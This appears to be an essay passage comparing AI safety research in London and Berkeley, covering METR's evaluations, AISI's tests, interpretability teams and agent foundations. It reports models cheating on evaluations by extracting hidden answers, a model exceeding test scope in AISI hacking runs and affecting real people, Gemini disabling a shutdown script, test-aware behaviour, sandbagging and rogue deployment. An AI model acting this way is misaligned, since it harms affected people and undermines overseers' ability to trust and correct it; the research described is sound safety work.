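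The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

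Cheating makes a capability score depend on a model's propensities. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Counting them as failures may understate what the model can do, but counting them as successes makes the score partly a measure of willingness to cheat.

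### Checking Anthropic's risk report

METR has also begun to review companies' claims about the safety of their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims, among other things, that the models probably have no strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic could probably limit much of the harm from some other forms of misalignment.

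Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the argument but not independently check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

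METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That section covers the danger that AI might take over or greatly speed up research, including AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

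In May, METR had accepted the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report on the same danger, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own evaluations. It found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

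### Misuse in London and loss of control in Berkeley

Someone could still argue that the cities do different kinds of evaluation. On this view, researchers in London test whether people could misuse AI, because a government funds their work and governments worry about hackers and terrorists. Researchers in Berkeley test for loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways people can no longer direct or stop.

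AISI studies a much wider range of risks than METR. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it evaluates risks to national security and public safety. Its tests cover chemistry, biology and hacking. It has also run large experiments on how AI models persuade people, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* looks at how many people in the UK turn to AI for emotional support. METR's time horizon tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and none of its main projects is about weapons. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes scaling up its assessment of loss-of-control risk across the industry.

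Even METR's capability tests mostly serve that purpose. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research and explicitly excluded the model's alignment. Faster AI research matters for loss of control because it could leave people less time to notice and fix problems in each new generation of models.

But Apollo doesn't fit this version of the claim. It is in London and studies scheming, which is a clear case of loss of control. Its subject is closer to METR's than to AISI's work on chemistry and biology. Apollo and METR have also moved closer together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk of "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where AI agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. An agent would presumably need to scheme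 to keep that up for long. The main remaining difference is between testing propensities and testing capabilities.

AISI is also hard to classify, because it tests models for autonomy as well as for hacking, chemistry and biology. Its autonomy tests cover some of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The best models completed about 5% of these tasks in 2023 and about 60% in 2025. The tests measure only what models can do, in environments simpler than the real internet, but a model copying itself without permission is a textbook loss-of-control scenario.

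The same test can reveal both kinds of risk. In August 2026 AISI reported on an evaluation of the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. It had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had set out to learn how useful the model would be to a human attacker, but it also found that the model would do things nobody had authorised. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests, and it published its own investigation of alignment failures alongside Anthropic's in October.

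There are exceptions in Berkeley too. Dawn Song's group at UC Berkeley built *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce more than 1,500 real software vulnerabilities. It is as relevant to misuse as AISI's work on hacking. METR doesn't work only for companies, and its president described AI agent incidents to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Researchers in both cities study AI control, at Redwood in Berkeley and at AISI in London.

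Testing for chemical and biological misuse seems to be a London speciality in this comparison, and it exists there because of AISI. Loss of control is a major subject in both cities, so the difference between them is narrower than originally suggested.

### AISI's size and METR's address

The best argument for the claim is AISI's size. It has about four times as many technical staff as METR, so it can run chemistry, biology, hacking, persuasion and autonomy tests at the same time, and repeat them as new models come out. METR has to choose what to test, because a time horizon evaluation takes it at least one or two weeks. It warns that limited capacity may lead it to skip some models. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it still had no published horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

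The best argument against describing evaluations as London work is that METR, which produced one of the field's most widely discussed measurements, is in Berkeley. Its work is also connected to other research in Berkeley, and people there pay attention to it. METR studies loss of control, the worry that motivated much of the city's older conceptual research, and tries to find out how close present models are to making it a practical problem.

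These arguments don't conflict, because one is about how many people do the work and the other is about where important work gets done. But London's lead could be small or even nonexistent if only evaluations for loss of control counted. On the 2026 head counts, METR makes up 21% of Berkeley's technical researchers. If all 35 people at Apollo count, London has a higher share if at least seven AISI staff work on these evaluations. If only half of Apollo counts, London needs 24. AISI almost certainly has seven such people, given its work on autonomy and alignment, but it is much less clear whether it has 24.

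## Interpretability and where the Bay Area begins

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found a partial remedy for models that behave well only because they recognise a test, which was to change the model from the inside. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on the company's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at noticing tests. Jack Lindsey's team looked at the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. They compared the activations for a prompt about being in a test with those for a prompt about talking to a real user. If v is the difference between the two lists, and h is the model's activations during an evaluation, the correction is

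h → h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. With this correction, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

Anthropic is based in San Francisco, but Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind drew the broadest lesson from this work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the work to explain why they had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer neural networks.

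Full reverse engineering means working out what every part of a network computes and how the parts together produce its behaviour. In principle, this would let researchers check a model for hidden goals. The pragmatic approach starts from a particular safety question and uses whatever evidence helps answer it, such as the model's activations or just its written reasoning. Lindsey's team had a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet 4.5's internals, but the correction was still useful.

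### The London teams

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hoped each item would stand for one recognisable concept. At first the team mostly measured how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, admitted to learning little from this. The team learned more by testing the technique on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting what might be happening in a model when nobody knew what to look for, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

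Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't rule out that full reverse engineering could work eventually, but they list several obstacles. One is self-repair. When researchers switch off part of a network to see what it does, other parts can compensate and hide the effect. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* similarly argues that interpretability can improve safeguards but probably won't make them highly reliable.

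Some of the team's work no longer involves a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they told it that shutdown had absolute priority, it complied every time. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that their approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability. Classing the whole team as interpretability researchers is therefore based partly on their skills and history.

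The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a Model Transparency team in London that works to keep evaluations and monitoring reliable as models become harder to read. According to AISI's 2026 *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, the team combines white-box methods, which look at a model's internals, with black-box ones. In December 2025, AISI published the team's comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The team uses interpretability to support evaluations, so its work could be classed as either.

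The London teams have close ties. Bloom, who leads Model Transparency, had Nanda as a mentor and wrote a software package for sparse autoencoders, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom* profile. London also had a third group, at Apollo Research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field in January 2025 and had six Apollo researchers among its authors. Bilal Chughtai, one of the survey's two lead authors, is also an author of the DeepMind post from that December, so at least one of the six moved to another London-based employer. By 2026 Apollo was describing its main research as a science of scheming.

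### The San Francisco teams

Anthropic's team began with a more ambitious goal, which Amodei, the company's chief executive, compared to a very precise MRI scan that would reveal everything going on inside a model. Some of the team's newer tools translate activations into words instead.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers reward the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry much of the information in the activation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The training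 doesn't directly reward true descriptions, though, and the researchers used other methods to check what they found. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a different tool, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers.

Goodfire, a startup in San Francisco, does both kinds of interpretability. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes using probes, which are simple classifiers that run on a model's activations, to catch models that get high scores by cheating. Other researchers at the company are still trying to understand whole networks.

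Transluce, also in the Bay Area, is harder to classify. McAleese's 2025 count lists it under interpretability, but its website now divides its research into incident investigations, evaluations and training models for oversight. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's alignment evaluations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo, METR and Goodfire as the other assessors. Two evaluation organisations and two groups known for interpretability now do the same sort of work for OpenAI.

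### ARC's attempt to calculate behaviour

ARC, in the town of Berkeley, wants explanations of neural networks that predict their outputs at least as well as repeated runs do.

A single artificial neuron shows the idea. Suppose the neuron adds up many random inputs, and the total follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The neuron outputs the total when it is positive and 0 otherwise. One way to find its average output is to run it on 100 random inputs, which typically gives an answer within about 15% of the truth. The other way is to work from the neuron's structure, which gives the exact answer without running it at all:

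average output = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

Explaining what a single neuron computes is a textbook exercise. Explaining a large network is harder because each neuron's inputs depend on many others, and training creates dependencies that nobody chose. A useful explanation has to account for the dependencies that matter.

Success would be most useful for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, testers who try a million random inputs have about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. A calculation from the network's structure might estimate the risk without testers having to see the failure.

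ARC's work fits the definition of interpretability very well, because it studies a network's internal workings to predict its behaviour. But its methods are mathematical, and its explanations don't have to be readable by a person, as most interpretability researchers want theirs to be. McAleese classifies ARC's four people as theorists, which supports the idea that theory is based in Berkeley, though not theory about agents. If they are counted as interpretability researchers instead, they are evidence against the idea that interpretability is done only in London.

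### How the boundary changes the count

The names on recent papers can be used to correct McAleese's list and give a rough count of interpretability researchers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* has eight authors, which serves as an estimate of the size of DeepMind's team. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues number 20, all at Anthropic. Goodfire's paper on cheating and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) have 20 different authors between them. Some of these people probably work on other teams or in other cities.

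For the whole Bay Area, the table combines the 156 people on the longer Berkeley list, 60 technical safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Goodfire's 20 authors.

| Boundary | Interpretability researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| London, counting only DeepMind's eight authors | 8 of 120 | 7% |
| Town of Berkeley, with ARC under theory | 0 of 125 | 0% |
| Town of Berkeley, with ARC under interpretability | 4 of 125 | 3% |
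| Longer Berkeley list, with ARC but not Transluce under interpretability | 14 of 156 | 9% |
| Longer Berkeley list, with ARC and Transluce under interpretability | 29 of 156 | 19% |
| Whole Bay Area, with ARC but not Transluce under interpretability | 54 of 236 | 23% |

London has more interpretability researchers than the town of Berkeley on the strict list, however ARC is classified. On the longer list, London has fewer unless some of AISI's team are counted. It would need three people from AISI to lead if Transluce is no longer an interpretability group, and 15 if Transluce still is.

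The whole Bay Area has far more interpretability researchers than London. It is less certain that a larger share of its safety researchers work on interpretability, because the count of 60 company staff dates from 2025 and is probably too low by now. If we include ten people at AISI, London's share rises to 15%. The Bay Area's share would still be higher if it had fewer than 360 safety researchers in total, but it might well have more than that by the end of 2026.

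London also appears to have a smaller share of interpretability researchers than the field as a whole. At least 20% of the researchers on McAleese's list work on interpretability. To match that share, London would need about 24 of its 120 researchers working on it, three times DeepMind's eight authors. So London leans toward interpretability only in comparison with the town of Berkeley, and only if the comparison leaves out a company a short train ride away.

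### Whether the two regions agree

On 3 December 2026, about a year after the DeepMind post, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward new research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

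The two teams gave somewhat different reasons. Nanda's team was disappointed with the progress of full reverse engineering and thought newer models offered better problems. Lindsey put more weight on demand from the rest of the company. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor its written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also needed to explain incidents such as the one during AISI's hacking tests, and those investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

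The two teams also work differently. Nanda's team likes to choose an objective task early and aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is promising. Lindsey's team is more willing to explore first and find a use later. One project Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", and the researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a pattern in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to its usual persona. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think this approach works partly because Lindsey's team gets to study new models before almost anyone else. Working at an AI company gives DeepMind's team that advantage too.

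The two teams did not reach this agreement independently. The DeepMind post used Lindsey's work on Sonnet 4.5 as its main example, and Lindsey helped the DeepMind team compare the two approaches. The teams evidently learn from each other despite the distance, which makes it less likely that location explains what they believe.

The strongest dissent comes from other people in the Bay Area. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding, comparing it to using a proper debugger on a broken program instead of printing a few values and guessing. It also argues that someone who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future models may be very different from today's.

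The OpenAI researcher also points to progress. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. With a newer method, researchers can explain behaviours of similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the method requires training a special model from scratch, so it hasn't yet made existing models easier to understand. A commenter on the post argued that to be sure of any explanation, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which would take almost as much detail as the network itself contains.

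Goodfire's Nick Cammarata is more optimistic. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the units examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on what counts as one job. The work is contentious, but OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in it during talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

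If Cammarata is right, the apparent tangling of concepts, one of the obstacles the DeepMind team listed, largely disappears. Self-repair and the difficulty of following a model through hours of reasoning and tool use would remain. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would need more work to predict what the whole network will do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) hasn't abandoned this line of research either. Its Alignment Project lists, as an open problem, showing how methods for breaking down activations could work on models that do much of their reasoning internally.

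## Agent foundations and conceptual alignment

The claim about Berkeley concerns research that often needs no neural network. Researchers in agent foundations look for definitions and proofs about how agents should reason and make decisions. They want results that hold for any agent, including kinds that nobody has built.

Ordinary decision theory treats an agent as standing outside the world it acts on, like a chess player at a board. A real AI system would be part of its world. It couldn't hold a complete model of that world, because the model would have to include the computer that stores it. If it could rewrite itself or build other agents, it would also have to reason about minds at least as capable as its own.

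### Why an agent can't easily trust its successor

Abram Demski, who did agent foundations research at MIRI until 2024, works mainly on this last difficulty, known as the tiling problem. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) describes it as the question of when agents that can modify themselves will preserve certain desirable properties, such as those that make them safe.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules strong enough for arithmetic. The agent could build a successor that thinks faster but also acts only after proving in T that its actions are safe. Before building it, the agent must prove that the successor will take only safe actions.

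It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because it can't predict what a faster thinker will do. But it knows that the successor will take an action b only after proving in T that b is safe. So it needs to prove, for every b:

if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe

The agent already relies on T for its own decisions, but the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove a statement of the form "if T proves P, then P" only when T can already prove P. The agent can therefore prove the line above for a particular action only if it could prove that action safe anyway. If it could prove the line for every action, it could prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. An agent that follows this rule can't approve even an exact copy of itself on general grounds.

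One possible solution is to give the successor a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then each generation has to use a weaker system than the one before. Another possible solution is to replace proof with probability. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described "logical inductors", which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them and can learn to trust their own later judgements. That helps an agent trust itself, but the agent also needs to know when to trust a different, more capable one.

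No present AI system waits for a proof before it acts, but Demski gives two reasons why this matters. AI systems may one day have to decide whether to preserve the safety of the systems they build, and people have to decide when they can justifiably trust an AI. In both cases, whoever is deciding has to rely on general principles because they can't predict a more intelligent system in detail. It's unclear how much results about idealised agents help with these decisions, and much of the disagreement over agent foundations is about that question.

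### Arguments in prose and theories of neural networks

Most conceptual alignment is in prose, and much of it is about the AI systems that companies are building now.

A typical example is the "counting argument" about scheming, which Joe Carlsmith examined in a long report in 2023. Training rewards a model whose goal is to behave well, but it also rewards a model that has some other goal and behaves well to gain power later. Far more possible goals fit the second kind of model than the first, so training seems more likely to produce the second kind, a schemer. Critics reply that training doesn't pick goals at random, and that similar counting would wrongly predict that neural networks only memorise their training data. There are no theorems in this debate, and tests like Apollo's on covert actions settle only parts of it.

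The mathematical theory of neural networks can be as abstract as agent foundations, but it is about how real networks learn and what they compute. Examples include ARC's attempt to calculate a network's behaviour and singular learning theory, which Timaeus uses to study how networks develop during training. If all of this counts as "theory", both cities have plenty, but it isn't what people usually have in mind when they describe Berkeley.

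### MIRI's changes of direction

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided the assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities, including the rationalist one.

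MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013, but only for about four years. From 2017 to 2020, it put most of its effort into new research directions that needed a lot of engineering. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Garrabrant, Demski and others kept working on agent foundations throughout, with MIRI's support on a smaller scale. So even at the organisation that gave Berkeley its reputation, agent foundations was a secondary activity for the last seven years or so.

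In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and policymakers and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until artificial general intelligence. One person at MIRI dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was the organisation's greater strength in the longer term and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce safety standards.

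At that point MIRI still planned to expand its research team, but less than six months later it gave up on agent foundations. According to MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work", but AI was improving so fast that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group with restricted funding.

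People who valued the research were divided about the decision. One critic asked why an organisation that wanted governments to halt AI development wouldn't support the research that a halt would allow time for. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and thought it was good that the team existed, but that MIRI's leaders weren't hopeful enough about agent foundations to keep funding it.

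That reply doesn't fully answer the critic, because slow progress matters less if a halt gives researchers more time. But Soares and Yudkowsky also wanted to put the money elsewhere because they believed people shouldn't attempt to align superintelligent AI at their current ability, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. On that view, even a long halt wouldn't make agent foundations the most urgent thing to fund, although the critic pointed out that the smarter people would presumably want earlier work to build on.

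Another supporter of the team drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that this research might be critical and should be ready for when AI systems can help with it, but decided not to publish it after talking to the team. An independent institution could choose its own agenda, control its own budget and raise money from funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics.

### Where the researchers went

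After Demski had been out of work for a month, no such institution had appeared. Demski had spent much of the first half of 2024 dealing with the decision, and later applying for grants and jobs. None had come through, so Demski set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters pay a creator each month. A commenter calculated that a salary would require hundreds of supporters at the highest suggested level.

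Supporters of the former MIRI team also set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, and applied for funding on behalf of several of its members. They received only small amounts, and the researchers went back to applying for grants separately. AFFINE later moved into training. Its first seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in Hostačov, near Prague, with Demski among the mentors, according to AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*.

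The organisers write in *AFFINE a retrospective* that alignment research still lacks the right concepts for its central problems, and that funders and training programmes push newcomers toward questions they can answer within months. They think AI makes this worse because models are getting good at well-specified problems much faster than at finding the right problem to specify. They therefore told the 30 participants not to worry about producing anything. Participants found this hard to believe, and halfway through the month the organisers stopped the event to complain that people were paying too much attention to output.

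It's difficult to tell whether this works. Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, but that doesn't show anyone understood alignment better. If the work isn't judged by its output, outsiders have to rely mostly on the judgement of people who already share the organisers' view. Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah raised a different concern at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. He argued that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected and discussed how to make them more useful to researchers who run experiments.

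Demski also mentors fellows at MATS, in a stream on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. The advert for the stream, which was part of the summer 2026 programme, describes an applicant's fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". The stream is only weak evidence of agent foundations research in Berkeley, because although most MATS fellows work there, some work in London and mentors can agree to remote work.

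Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, runs a conference series devoted to agent foundations. The third conference took place at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, with room for about 35 people and sessions on decision theory, causality and logical induction, according to Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*. Iliad has also held a larger conference every August since 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, which covers agent foundations, theories of neural networks and other subjects.

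Iliad does much of its teaching in London. Iliad's *Announcement* of its month-long course lists agent foundations among the topics and LISA as the venue. Iliad later scheduled the August course in Berkeley, straight after the conference, but kept autumn courses and a three-month fellowship at LISA. For another fellowship starting in October, Iliad (2026) let applicants choose between London and the Bay Area.

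| Activity in 2026 | Place | Planned or actual size | Devoted to agent foundations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations conference, March | Pittsburgh | about 35 | Yes |
| AFFINE seminar, April to May | Near Prague | 30 | Partly |
| Dovetail fellowship, by June | Remote, UK residents only | 4 to 6 | Yes |
| Iliad conference, August | Berkeley | 150 to 200 | Partly |
| Iliad courses, April to November | London, with one in Berkeley | not stated | Partly |

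Berkeley still hosts the largest of these events, but many of the researchers who spend a week there discussing agent foundations live elsewhere. Vanessa Kosoy, who spoke at the first Iliad conference, works with the Israeli non-profit ALTER. Iliad also listed Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind as a speaker that year.

### A theorem from Google DeepMind

DeepMind, where Everitt works, has its own research on the theory of agents. Some of it uses causal diagrams to work out what an agent has an incentive to influence or find out. In 2025, Jonathan Richens, Everitt and two colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, even if nobody deliberately gave it one.

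The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door, and we want to know how likely the agent thinks that is. We offer the agent a choice of two goals for 100 presses of the button: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent will pursue whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. When k is low, it will choose "more than k", and as we raise k, it will eventually switch. If it switches at around 70, it is acting as if the door opens about 70% of the time.

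We can recover the agent's estimates for the whole environment by repeating this for other actions and situations. The estimates get more accurate as the agent makes fewer mistakes and handles longer goals. The result depends on the agent planning ahead, because an agent that cares only about the next moment needn't have such a model. It also assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, which real agents usually can't, and it doesn't show where the model is in a neural network.

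This theorem is about agents in general, so it counts as agent foundations under the definition used here, and it came from a London company. McAleese's 2025 count leaves out such work because it lists DeepMind's whole team under miscellaneous research. If three of the team's 30 people work on this kind of theory, London's location quotient for agent foundations rises from 0 to 1.4, though including independent researchers missing from the count might raise Berkeley's too.

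### British money for mathematical safety research

ARIA, the research funding agency in London, has a much larger programme, *Safeguarded AI*, that is easy to mistake for agent foundations. It has £59 million for research on using mathematical proof to make AI systems safe. In the original plan, people would write a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI could affect and a specification of what the AI must and mustn't do. The AI would then have to prove that its actions would meet the specification if the model was accurate, and a computer could check the proof quickly.

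Like the agent in the tiling problem, such a system acts only on proof. But an engineer using this method wants a guarantee about one particular system, such as a controller for an electricity grid, and doesn't need a theory of what agents are. Most of the programme's mathematics concerns languages for describing uncertain processes and checking software.

Not much of that mathematics is from London either. Of the 22 theory teams that ARIA lists, two include University College London, three are at Oxford, and others are as far away as Tallinn and Pisa. One of the few teams that clearly do agent foundations, led by Kosoy, studies how to give guarantees about agents that learn.

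ARIA supports agent foundations more directly through a set of 15 smaller grants of up to £500,000. *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists one for Kosoy's group, CORAL, and another for Dovetail Research. Together these groups employ seven of the eight people in McAleese's agent foundations category, the best available list of the field's groups. A London agency therefore now helps to fund nearly everyone on that list, though the grants may not cover all the groups' costs.

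Dovetail is also connected to Berkeley's past through its leader, Alex Altair, who used to be a fellow at MIRI. In 2025, after the ARIA grant, Dovetail said it was especially looking for new members in Britain. By 2026, its funding conditions limited its ten-week fellowship to applicants living in the UK. Fellows earned £30 an hour to find formal definitions and prove theorems, often about the models of the world that agents contain. One has been trying to extend the DeepMind result. Dovetail has no office, however, so its ties are to Britain more than to London.

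Funding for this work may not last. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway, citing METR's measurements as evidence. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to mathematical tools, according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. By October 2026, the programme was offering £20 million for secure software with machine-checked proofs, as listed in ARIA's *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible*.

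ARIA and MIRI both changed course because AI was advancing faster than they had planned for. MIRI decided there was too little time for theory, while ARIA kept its mathematicians but wanted their results to be useful sooner. Neither response favours slow research on what an agent is.

### The Alignment Project

AISI has tried to attract theorists who have never worked on AI safety. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with about £15 million. Irving (2025) told mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean that one of the project's main aims was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety. AISI also organised an invitation-only conference in central London in October 2025.

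UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI and its partners chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications across 42 countries and increased the total funding to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Each project had to address at least one of two questions from UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Researchers could work on the first without any theory of agents, but the second overlaps with agent foundations.

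The three projects that UK AISI chose to illustrate the range are all based in North America. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what happens when designers can make an agent forget things. Their work is close to agent foundations, but it starts from economics and is meant for deployed systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training outcomes more predictable. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building an AI that judges hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own.

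Three examples out of 60 can't establish where most of the money went, but they show that the £27 million can't all be counted as London research. At best, London has some influence over theory done elsewhere through AISI, whose staff help choose the problems and advise grantees. That influence may shrink, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

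Principia, a new research group under Andrew Saxe, is a clearer example of theoretical work in London itself. It advertised for two or three fellows on six-month contracts to study how modern machine-learning systems form internal representations and apply them to new cases. This is theoretical research on neural networks, not agent foundations.

### Essays, forecasts and strategy

The case for Berkeley as the conceptual city may not depend on agent foundations, since much of the influential writing about how AI could go wrong comes from there. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, after MIRI had stopped employing the agent foundations team. The AI Futures Project, also in Berkeley, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and humans may lose control. Researchers at Redwood test control methods and also write about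 which threats those methods should address.

The reply is plausible and fits the non-technical head count. Eight of the 14 people on the strict Berkeley list work at the AI Futures Project or AI Impacts, which both study how AI is likely to develop. But eight people wouldn't make a large community in either city, and some organisations are well known because they write for the public.

LessWrong is weaker evidence of what Berkeley researchers work on than it seems, because a Berkeley organisation runs the site but people can post from anywhere. London researchers also write conceptual arguments that a count of laboratories or job titles would miss. Nanda's team at DeepMind argued publicly about which kinds of interpretability are worth doing, and Apollo has to reason about why future models might scheme before it can design experiments to test this. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in London,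 works on how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale.

A proper test would start with a year of posts, reports and papers on alignment, including work published outside LessWrong. Readers who didn't know the authors would label each piece as agent foundations, other conceptual work, theory of neural networks or something else. Whoever ran the test could then find out where each author lived at the time, and divide the number of authors in each city who wrote conceptual work by the total number of safety researchers there. Counting authors as well as posts would prevent one prolific blogger from skewing the result.

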